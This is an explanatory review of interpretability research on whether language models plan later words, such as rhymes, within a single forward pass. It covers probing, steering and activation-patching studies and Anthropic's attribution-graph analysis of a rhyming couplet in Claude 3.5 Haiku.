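# Evidence that language models plan ahead within a single forward pass

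## What does planning ahead mean for a model that writes one token at a time?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run only has to predict the next token, yet several research groups have found traces inside these networks of words that the model writes several tokens later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. They often call this planning, but whether that is the right word depends on what the traces do.

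### From one token to the next

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The network first turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector that the layers update is called the *residual stream*, and its value at a particular layer and token is an *activation*. Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta has made public, has 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*). Researchers often find that one direction in this space of vectors represents a recognisable concept, and they call such a direction a *feature*.

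Each layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes attention as a kind of lookup. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a *key*, which serves as an index entry for the token's content, and a *value*, which holds the content. For a later token, the head computes a *query*, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and adds the values whose keys match best to the later token's residual stream. By the paper's count, the prediction made at token 101 in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

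The software stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that this leaves the vectors at earlier positions frozen. The cache also holds no extra information. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) treats keys and values as functions of the residual stream, so a program could recompute them from it at any time.

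If a model forms a representation of a coming rhyme at a line break, later tokens can use it but can't change it at that position. Attention in each layer uses only what earlier tokens had computed by that layer, so a representation that first appears in layer 30 can help later tokens only in layers above 30.

### What "a single forward pass" covers

A *forward pass* is one run of the network through its layers for one token. As Beckmann and Butlin count them, a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes, although the software can process a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available in advance. A line of verse therefore takes many passes to write. Planning "within a single forward pass" means only that a representation of a later word arises during the pass over one token, such as the line break, without the model having written any reasoning about that word. Later passes then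 use the representation through attention. The phrase is close to the title of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, the workshop forerunner of Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a model reasoning "in its head", meaning during the forward pass rather than in a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

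Beckmann and Butlin use a thought experiment to show where such a plan is located. Suppose a different model takes over halfway through a rhyming line. It receives the words so far but not the first model's activations, so it has to compute its own and may well plan a different ending. If the original model instead reprocesses the same text, it produces nearly identical activations. A reader therefore can't see the plan in the transcript, but the transcript and the model's weights together almost completely determine it.

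### Improvising a rhyme, or choosing it first

In Ma and Rui's example, the first line ends in "fright" and the second is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The *cue* is the word that sets the constraint, "fright", and the *target* is the word that has to satisfy it, "night".

A model could write this second line in two ways. It could improvise, choosing "and", "hoped", "that" and so on because each fits what came before, and dealing with the rhyme only at the last word. It would then need a word that rhymes with "fright" and makes sense after "end the". Attention can still reach back to "fright" at that point, so the only risk in waiting is that the model may have written a line that no rhyming word can sensibly finish. Alternatively, the model could choose "night" at the line break, or even at "fright", and then write a line in which "night" fits naturally.

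*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) recounts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out to show that their model did not plan ahead. They expected to find two parallel paths, one making sure the last word of a line made sense and the other making sure it rhymed. They changed their minds after studying a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit.

A model can write the same line whether or not it planned ahead, so the evidence has to come from its activations. What counts as evidence depends on how we define planning.

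### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in "latent planning" only if it meets two conditions. Suppose the model has read *n* tokens and holds a representation of some token or concept *t*. The first condition, forward planning, requires that this representation cause the model to output *t* at position *n + k*, where *k* is greater than 1 to exclude ordinary next-token prediction. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation cause the model to output a context that "licenses" *t*, meaning a context in which *t* belongs. For example, a model might write "an" because it already represents "accountant" as a later word.

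*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but defines the first more loosely. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of the goal tokens. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Neither definition requires the early representation to help cause the goal tokens. Planning is *successful* when the early representation does help cause them and the words in between make them more likely.

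Suppose a researcher can read "night" from the activations at the line break, but this information has no effect on what the model writes. Maar and colleagues could call this unsuccessful forward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would not call it planning. The difference matters little in practice for Maar and colleagues' experiments, because they study successful forward planning. It matters more for studies that only read the word from the activations, so "forward planning" is best kept for cases where the information causally affects what the model writes. The two accounts of backward planning also differ slightly. Making a word more likely is a matter of degree and fairly easy to measure, whereas Hanna and Ameisen concede that it is hard to quantify whether a context licenses one particular word.

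Maar and colleagues also distinguish *implicit* planning, in which the plan is represented in hidden activations, from *explicit* planning, in which the model writes its plan out as text. Hanna and Ameisen call these "latent" and "verbalized" planning. *Axes of Planning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead uses "implicit" for saving information that may be useful later and "explicit" for changing present output to meet a future constraint. In that usage, choosing a rhyme in advance is explicit planning even if the model never writes the plan down. The post calls hidden plans "internalized" and written plans "externalized". Maar and colleagues' definitions are more convenient here because the dispute is about hidden plans.

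### A ladder of evidence

Hanna and Ameisen set a demanding standard for planning, and one of their examples shows why. In it, a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier trained on the model's activations could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan to continue the series, because each number follows from the one before. Predicting a model's later output from its activations is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself.

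The other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin as early as the token "Texas", and deleting it there may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But anyone can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital. Unless the representation of Austin helps to produce "is", the model has retrieved a fact early and kept it, without any backward planning.

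The evidence thus comes in three grades, each harder to obtain than the last:

1. The target can be decoded from an activation before the model writes it.
2. That activation causes the target, in that changing the one changes the other.
3. The activation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the target.

Ma and Rui name the lower two. A *planning-compatible representation* lets a classifier decode the coming rhyme much better than representations at other positions do. A *causally active planning site* is a position and layer where swapping in an activation from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output toward that rhyme. Neither term covers the words between the position and the rhyme.

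For the third grade, an intervention that changes the middle of a line may just produce different words that suit the new ending no better. Maar and colleagues check this by regeneration. They take the second line of a couplet, remove its last word and the entire first line, and let the model complete what remains. For example, they cut "trick" from the end of "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme with. If it still produces words from the right rhyme family more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, the middle of the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

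### Probes, steering and patching

Three tools supply most of the evidence.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Ma and Rui used one of the simplest kinds, which multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability for each token. They trained it on 1,000 couplets, using the rhyme the model went on to write as the correct answer, and tested it on 200 others. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a readable form. This is the lowest grade of evidence, because it does not show that the model uses the information. If attention heads at a line break attend to "fright", the activations there will contain the sound of "fright" whether or not any later computation uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that recovered a property well above chance even when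 that property was random noise in the data, and concludes that networks encode some things incidentally. Probes can also rely on something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency standing in for part of speech, an example given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

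*Steering* is one such intervention: the researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation to see how the output changes. To push a couplet from the "sick" rhymes to the "pain" rhymes, Maar and colleagues average the activations at the end of many first lines of each kind, subtract the "sick" average from the "pain" average, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at one layer and one token. If the second line then ends in "rain", something at that token can determine the rhyme. The stronger the push, the weaker the evidence about the unsteered model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a case in which researchers fixed a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model said it was the bridge. That proves the feature can affect the output, but in a state the model would never reach on its own.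 Adding 1.5 times a difference taken from the model's own activations keeps it much closer to its normal operation. Hanna and Ameisen also push in the opposite direction, setting the features for a planned word to zero in cases where the model had succeeded, to test whether it had relied on them.

In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different prompt. Ma and Rui reran their "fright" line with "fear" in its place, then copied the activation at "fear" into the "fright" run. The second line then ended in "appear". "Fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing, so the patch mainly tests the effect of sound. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that what a patch tests depends on the choice of prompts and the direction of the swap. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it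 tests whether that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary.

Where the patch is made matters at least as much. Ma and Rui made this one at the cue, in a very low layer, which is hardly different from editing the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of planning. The same result from a patch at the line break would be much stronger evidence. They also ran controls at the cue, inserting either a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme appeared at a near-zero rate with either one, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Ma and Rui acknowledge that even with a clean patch, a representation might steer the output when a researcher inserts it but go unused when the model runs normally.

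## What can probes read about words not yet written?

Suppose the open-weight model GPT-J-6B reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and then writes "New York City". Its activation at "in" has to help produce "New", the next token, but it may also contain information about "York". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ordinary text and found that later tokens can often be read from a single earlier activation.

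Future Lens tested several ways of reading upcoming words from a single GPT-J activation. The simplest was a linear probe, trained separately for each layer and each number of tokens ahead. Another method used GPT-J itself as the decoder. It ran the model on an unrelated phrase, replaced the activation at the phrase's last token with the one being studied, and recorded what the model then predicted. Generic phrases such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" worked poorly, so Future Lens replaced the phrase with ten artificial input vectors, trained to draw out as much information about the upcoming words as possible.

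With the trained vectors, the model recovered the token two steps ahead ("York" in the example) more than 48% of the time. Linear probes reached about 25% at layer 14 of 28, and a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 20.1%. Accuracy peaked in the last layer for the next token but in the middle layers for later tokens.

The 48% needs careful interpretation because the decoder has more than the activation to work from. When it predicts "York" it already has "New", and when it predicts "City" it has "New York". The bigram model is therefore a fair comparison two tokens ahead, but Pal and colleagues have no such baseline for later tokens. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, and it is hard to tell how much of the 37% comes from the activation. They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted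 the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy two tokens ahead was much higher for predictable text, rising from 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where it gave one above 90%.

Ma and Rui had three open-weight models continue 1,200 sequences from the Pile, the text collection that Pal and colleagues had also used. They trained linear probes to predict the token *k* steps ahead from the activation alone, and counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as *k* grew. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better in any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

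Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their couplet experiment, where a probe at the line break predicts the coming rhyme far better from about the same distance. So activations for text in general don't contain whatever the couplet probes pick up. But an exact token is hard to predict, and a model could represent that its next paragraph will be about taxes without representing that paragraph's eighth word.

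### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, therefore looked for broader properties. They trained probes on a prompt's activations, before the model had written anything, to predict six things about the response:

- how many tokens it would contain
- how many steps a maths solution would take
- which animal a story would introduce
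- which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the main experiments used four chat models and the four base models they were built from, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the chat models, the probes' predictions of answer length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values. On the other four tasks the probes beat chance, which was 25% for the four animals, 20% for the five answer options and 50% for the last two properties. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on a second one, though less well. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes'.

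Dong and colleagues define "response planning" as the success of such a probe, but beating chance is a low bar. Some questions call for longer answers than others, so a probe could predict length fairly well from an activation that represents only the question. It could also predict whether an answer will be correct from how hard the question is. Testing on a second dataset rules out quirks of the first, but it doesn't rule out these explanations, because both datasets contain long-answer questions and hard questions.

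Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result with an intervention. They first repeated the probing on 1,000 children's stories, keeping the four most common animals for each model. In Llama-3-8B, the only model both teams probed, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) in every layer but the first, close to the original result. They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token, in all layers, with those from the second prompt. If the probe had detected the model's choice of animal, the story should now contain the second animal. For every model, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

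This is strong evidence that the activations at the last token do not determine the animal, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, because the patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged and the model could still attend to the story's opening sentence. Hanna and Ameisen give another reason to doubt that the model plans here. One continuation reads "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and many other animals are small and curious, so even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, the words before it show no sign of that choice. No one has run a comparable test on the other five tasks, and Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations influence what the model writes.

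Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode the entire next paragraph. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and decoded them in two ways. One was to copy them onto a paragraph break in an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other was a linear map into the vector space of SONAR, a separate model that can turn a vector back into text. They then scored the decoded paragraph by its cosine similarity to the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match:

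| What produced the paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the real paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full original context, generated again | 0.82 |

The activations at the break are thus about as informative as a five-token head start. They reveal the topic much better than the details. A language model judged that the linear map's text was at least in a related field 76% of the time, against 4% for the empty prompt, but that it shared details with some supporting facts only 3% of the time. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the activations just before it began, only 24% of the outlines had even minimal overlap in detail.

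Part of this success may come from the prompts, which listed the topics the text should cover. The activations at the break can carry over a topic from that list, while the empty prompt and the five-token head start did not include the list.

The timing of the information is better evidence about planning. Using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics, Pochinkov and colleagues applied the copying method to tokens on either side of the break. The decoded text's similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. If the model had written its first paragraph to lead into the second, we would expect the second topic to be readable earlier. As far as this method can detect, the model instead seems to represent each topic when it reaches that topic's paragraph.

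### Decisions decoded before the reasoning

A chain of thought often runs to hundreds of tokens. If a probe can read the answer before that reasoning starts, the answer is much further ahead than a rhyme at the end of a line would be.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five chat models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the colon. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so that 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, next to the model's own accuracy with and without written reasoning:

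| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Probes predict the answer less accurately beforehand when the written reasoning helps more. On the logic questions, the model apparently works out much of the answer while writing, and probes on the four other models had AUCs of only 0.69 to 0.78. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could decode the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it, while on difficult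 science questions the reasoning seemed to help the models reach the answer.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which flipped the answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. However, they added the vector at every token *after* the colon, so the experiment shows that the direction matters during the reasoning but leaves open whether the activation at the colon had already settled the answer. They got more direct evidence on that question by replacing the whole chain of thought with "...". The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach the answer they gave.

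*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict an action, namely whether two reasoning models would call a software tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped early in the reasoning and then rose to nearly 1. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first, while vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

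That example also suggests that the probe might be reading only whether some available tool fits the request. The prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes the list is empty. The model has to represent whether a tool fits in any case, and a probe that picked up only this would predict the decision well. The same worry applies to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which reports AUCs of 0.840 to 0.948 for predicting, from the first token of reasoning, whether a model will refuse a request. Harmful requests look different from harmless ones, so the prediction may rely on that difference.

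Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, partly avoid this problem by studying how the prediction changes during reasoning. After each sentence of a response, they had the model finish the response ten times and counted how often it showed a given behaviour, such as complying with a request it might refuse. They then trained linear probes to predict that frequency from the activation at the end of the sentence. Across four reasoning models and six behaviours, the probes correctly identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time.

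When prompts were resampled, between 23% and 88% of them led to different outcomes on different runs, depending on the model and behaviour. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying if its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance if it opened with "Alright, so I need to". In such cases the outcome is not settled at the start, so even a good probe can only detect a tendency.

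Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes on finished answers, where the behaviour had already happened, and found that these were much worse at predicting future behaviour. Recognising a refusal and anticipating one seem to depend on different features. They then used the prediction probe to choose among candidate sentences as the model wrote. On the refusal test, this could lower one model's compliance rate from 70% to 29% or raise it to 90%. The probe is therefore useful, but this result is little evidence about planning, because the method selects text without changing any activations. They compared their probes with random guessing and with the average outcome, so it is unclear how much a reader could have predicted from the reasoning so far.

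### Why a successful probe may not reveal a plan

A probe can predict a later word or answer well above chance for several reasons other than planning, and each requires a different control.

First, a large enough probe can give the right answer even if the model hasn't computed it, either by memorising its training examples or by computing the answer from information about the question in the activation. Testing the probe on new examples reveals memorisation. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes of increasing size to read a model's final answer to a synthetic logic puzzle from activations recorded before the model began reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, about what guessing would give.

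It does not detect a probe that has learned to solve the task. The best protection is to use a linear or very small probe, which can't compute much. Researchers can also retrain the probe on shuffled labels to see how well it does when there is nothing real to learn. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe with shuffled labels still got 43% where guessing should give 33%, because the model tended to discuss the answer options in order, and they did not count that experiment as evidence.

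The later text may also be predictable from the earlier text, as in the series 0, 2, 4, 6. The control is a baseline that is given the text but no activations. Simple baselines use word frequencies or bigrams. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, uses a better one. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe on the prompt's activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, against 0.621 for a classifier given only the text. When the model reasoned first, the probe stayed close to the text baseline until near the end. The first result is hard to explain by the wording of the prompt, and the second suggests that the model decided late when it reasoned. Most of the studies above would be more convincing with a comparison like this.

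A probe meant to read a later word can also succeed by reading a nearer one. When reasoning, a model often names several candidate answers before settling on one, and its activation just before it writes a name must contain that name. Han and colleagues trained one probe for the next candidate and another for the final answer, both on the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. On their logic puzzles, the probes read Qwen3.5-4B's next candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with about 23% for guessing, and its final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19%. A probe could read the final answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion named it, and 86% of the time one token before.

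The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using probes that drew on all the reasoning so far. The probes beat their baselines by 63 percentage points for the final answer but by only 23 for the next option. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. Because the model, the task and the probe all changed, they can't say what caused the reversal. Researchers who want to claim an early decision should train probes for both the final answer and the next option on their own data.

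Finally, the information may be present but unused, as with Hanna and Ameisen's animals. An intervention that tests for this has to measure the effect on the later output that the information is supposed to predict. In an exploratory test on their logic puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, so checking only the next word would have wrongly suggested that the patch had changed the answer.

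A failed intervention is not conclusive either. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that the direction from which a probe reads most easily may not be the best one for steering, even if the model uses the information. And a successful intervention on the target word doesn't show whether the model's plan affected the words leading up to it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They subtract a feature that points toward a later word at an earlier token. They call it planning only if this changes the next token and at least one of the tokens on the way to the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

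## How was a rhyme chosen in advance traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Lindsey and colleagues started with a word that a model had already written and traced what had produced it, whereas the probing studies chose something to predict, such as the length of an answer, and looked for it in the activations. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and the word was "rabbit", at the end of a couplet about a carrot. They traced much of what produced the word to activations at the line break before the second line. When they edited those activations, the rhyme changed, and so did some of the words leading up to it.

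### A readable copy of the network

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, describes how to address this by training a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates the outputs of the model's multi-layer perceptrons using features that people can label. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If its input passes a threshold, it becomes active and adds a vector to the imitated output of that layer and every layer above it. Training penalises the transcoder both for inaccurate imitation and for having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 on average are active at each token. To label a feature, researchers look mainly at the passages that activate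 it most strongly.

The imitation is far from perfect, with an average error of 21.7% for Haiku, where 0 is a perfect match. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the perceptrons in a smaller, 18-layer research model with a transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts, though they had left out prompts where the model was very confident.

For a single prompt, the researchers can correct the copy. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. They hold these patterns fixed in the copy, along with the scaling factors that the model applies between layers. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add an *error node* that supplies the difference. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives the same output as the original on this prompt,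 so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the influence of one feature on another linear. Feature *s* contributes *a* × *w* to feature *t*, where *a* is the activity of *s* and *w* is a weight summed over all direct routes from *s* to *t* on this prompt. The total input to *t* is the sum of these contributions, so researchers can calculate each source's share.

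An attribution graph maps these contributions from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the word the model wrote. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. A researcher then groups features with similar roles by hand, so that several features for rabbits become one "rabbit" node. Anthropic says that understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

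Fixing attention also means that the graph records that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head attended to the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for the next word, "Sally", shows a link from the earlier "Sally", but not the more interesting step of how the model found the name that had followed "Aunt" before. Error nodes limit the graph too, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path can't be traced back past one.

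### From "it" to "rabbit"

The prompt consisted of the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for the last word. In the order in which Haiku reads and writes the text, the main path runs like this:

1. Features at the token "it" activate features for rhyming with the sound "eet", "it" or "et".
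2. These rhyme features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. At "starving", the last token before the rhyme, the candidate features feed into "say rabbit" features, which raise the probability of "rabbit".

Other features promote the earlier sounds of possible endings, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". The candidate features are active only at the newline, so this information can reach later tokens only through attention. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why the heads at "starving" attend to the newline.

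The "rabbit" features at the newline seem to be the same ones that respond when the model reads the word "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found no separate features for planned words. Since the mention of a carrot might also activate the "rabbit" features, their activity alone doesn't show that the model is planning how the line will end. Better evidence of planning is that "rabbit" and "habit" both get their input from the rhyme features, although "habit" has no connection with carrots. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyme features, Haiku most often ended the line with "jaguar" or "cobra", which suit "a starving" just as well but don't rhyme with "grab it".

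### Changing the candidates

Everything in the graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, because the graph describes the copy. To test these hypotheses, Lindsey and colleagues edited the features in Haiku itself, at the newline. In one set of experiments, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and measured what came next. In another, they had Haiku write the whole second line 500 times for each edit. The table gives the most frequent endings they report.

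| Edit at the newline | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when Haiku writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
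| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The middle column fits the graph well. Without "rabbit", Haiku uses the other candidate, and without either candidate the probability is spread over many words. The rhyme edits change the sound of the ending, but the meaning of the line still calls for an animal, so Haiku seems to represent sound and meaning separately.

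The "green" edit is more informative, because "green" is a poor ending for "His hunger was like a starving". Haiku still ended the line with "green" at least 41% of the time, sometimes by adding a noun first, as in "gremlin green". When it could rewrite the whole line, it ended with "green" 73% of the time, although the injection was only a third as strong. The new lines led up to the word more naturally, as in "freeing it from the garden's green", but they no longer rhymed with the first line. Haiku could still attend to the first line, so if it normally chose the rhyme only at the last word, we would expect it to have restored the rhyme more often.

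The last column also shows that removing "rabbit" made "habit" less common over 500 full lines, down from 34% to 26%, and that the ending that gained was "it". This complicates Anthropic's summary, which describes Haiku planning "rabbit" and, once the researchers remove that concept, writing a line that ends in "habit". Even without any edit, "rabbit" ended only 22% of the lines. All 500 unedited lines started from the same prompt, so their activations at the newline were practically the same and can't have determined the ending by themselves. Haiku's plan at that point is more like a set of candidate words with different weights than a single choice, and the random choice of words early in the line must have helped to decide between them.

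One of the sample lines suggests that the features at the newline relate specifically to how the next line ends. With "rabbit" strongly suppressed, Haiku wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it". The edit had nearly eliminated "rabbit" as a last word, but the word still appeared earlier in this line. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The edits were large. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to minus 10 times their original activity, or minus 15 times in the first "green" experiment. They injected "green" at 15 times the maximum baseline activity in that experiment and at 5 times in the second. Smaller edits were enough in another case from the same paper, where the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Swapping Haiku's "Texas" features for "California" ones, with factors of only minus 2 and plus 2, changed the answer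 from Austin to Sacramento.

Setting a feature to minus 10 removes its normal effect and also pushes against the word. The drop in "rabbit" from 81% to 2% therefore shows that these features can block the word, but it is weaker evidence that Haiku depends on them. Hanna and Ameisen set features to zero, which tests dependence more directly.

### Steering at every token

Lindsey and colleagues next repeated the edit at different tokens, one at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". They measured the probability that the line would end in "green", and it rose only when they made the edit at the newline.

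The edit worked at the newline but had no effect at "starving", several words later and right before the ending. This is hard to explain if the model was improvising the rhyme. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model to write "green" next, the edit should have worked best at "starving". The feature apparently has to be present at the position from which later tokens get information about the ending.

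The result is also among the narrowest in the study, since it comes from a single poem. Lindsey and colleagues give the strength of their other edits but not of this one. Anthropic has released neither Haiku's weights nor the transcoder, and Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that nobody outside the company has been able to check the whole experiment. Other researchers have had to look for the effect in later Claude models or in open models, and Jacopin did not find it at the newline in small open models.

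### Words on the way to the rhyme

The edits so far concern the line's ending, but a model could remember a rhyme without using it to write the rest of the line. To test whether Haiku uses it, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This graph contains the same "rabbit" features at the newline. They promote features that are active before comparisons ending in a noun, which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline and let Haiku continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

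After "His hunger was", both "like" and "a" are reasonable, and Haiku's choice between them depends on a word it hasn't written yet. That step was missing from "The capital of Texas is Austin", so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. Lindsey and colleagues' paper also describes a second case of working backwards, where Haiku fits its arithmetic to an answer that the user has suggested.

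There is less evidence for this step than for the endings, only one graph, one changed continuation and a few printed lines for readers to judge. Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure whether the new middle of a line makes the new ending more likely, which Maar and colleagues' regeneration test does measure. The best available number is the rise in "green" endings from about 41% to 73% when Haiku generated the whole line. The comparison is imperfect because the edit was also weaker in that case, though a weaker edit should have made the rise smaller.

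### Twenty-five other poems

To test whether the effect was specific to the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, there were 50 lines, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

Some of the successes are good verse. Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other successes are strained, such as one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either close synonyms were counted as successes or the example is in the wrong place. If synonyms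 were counted, the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

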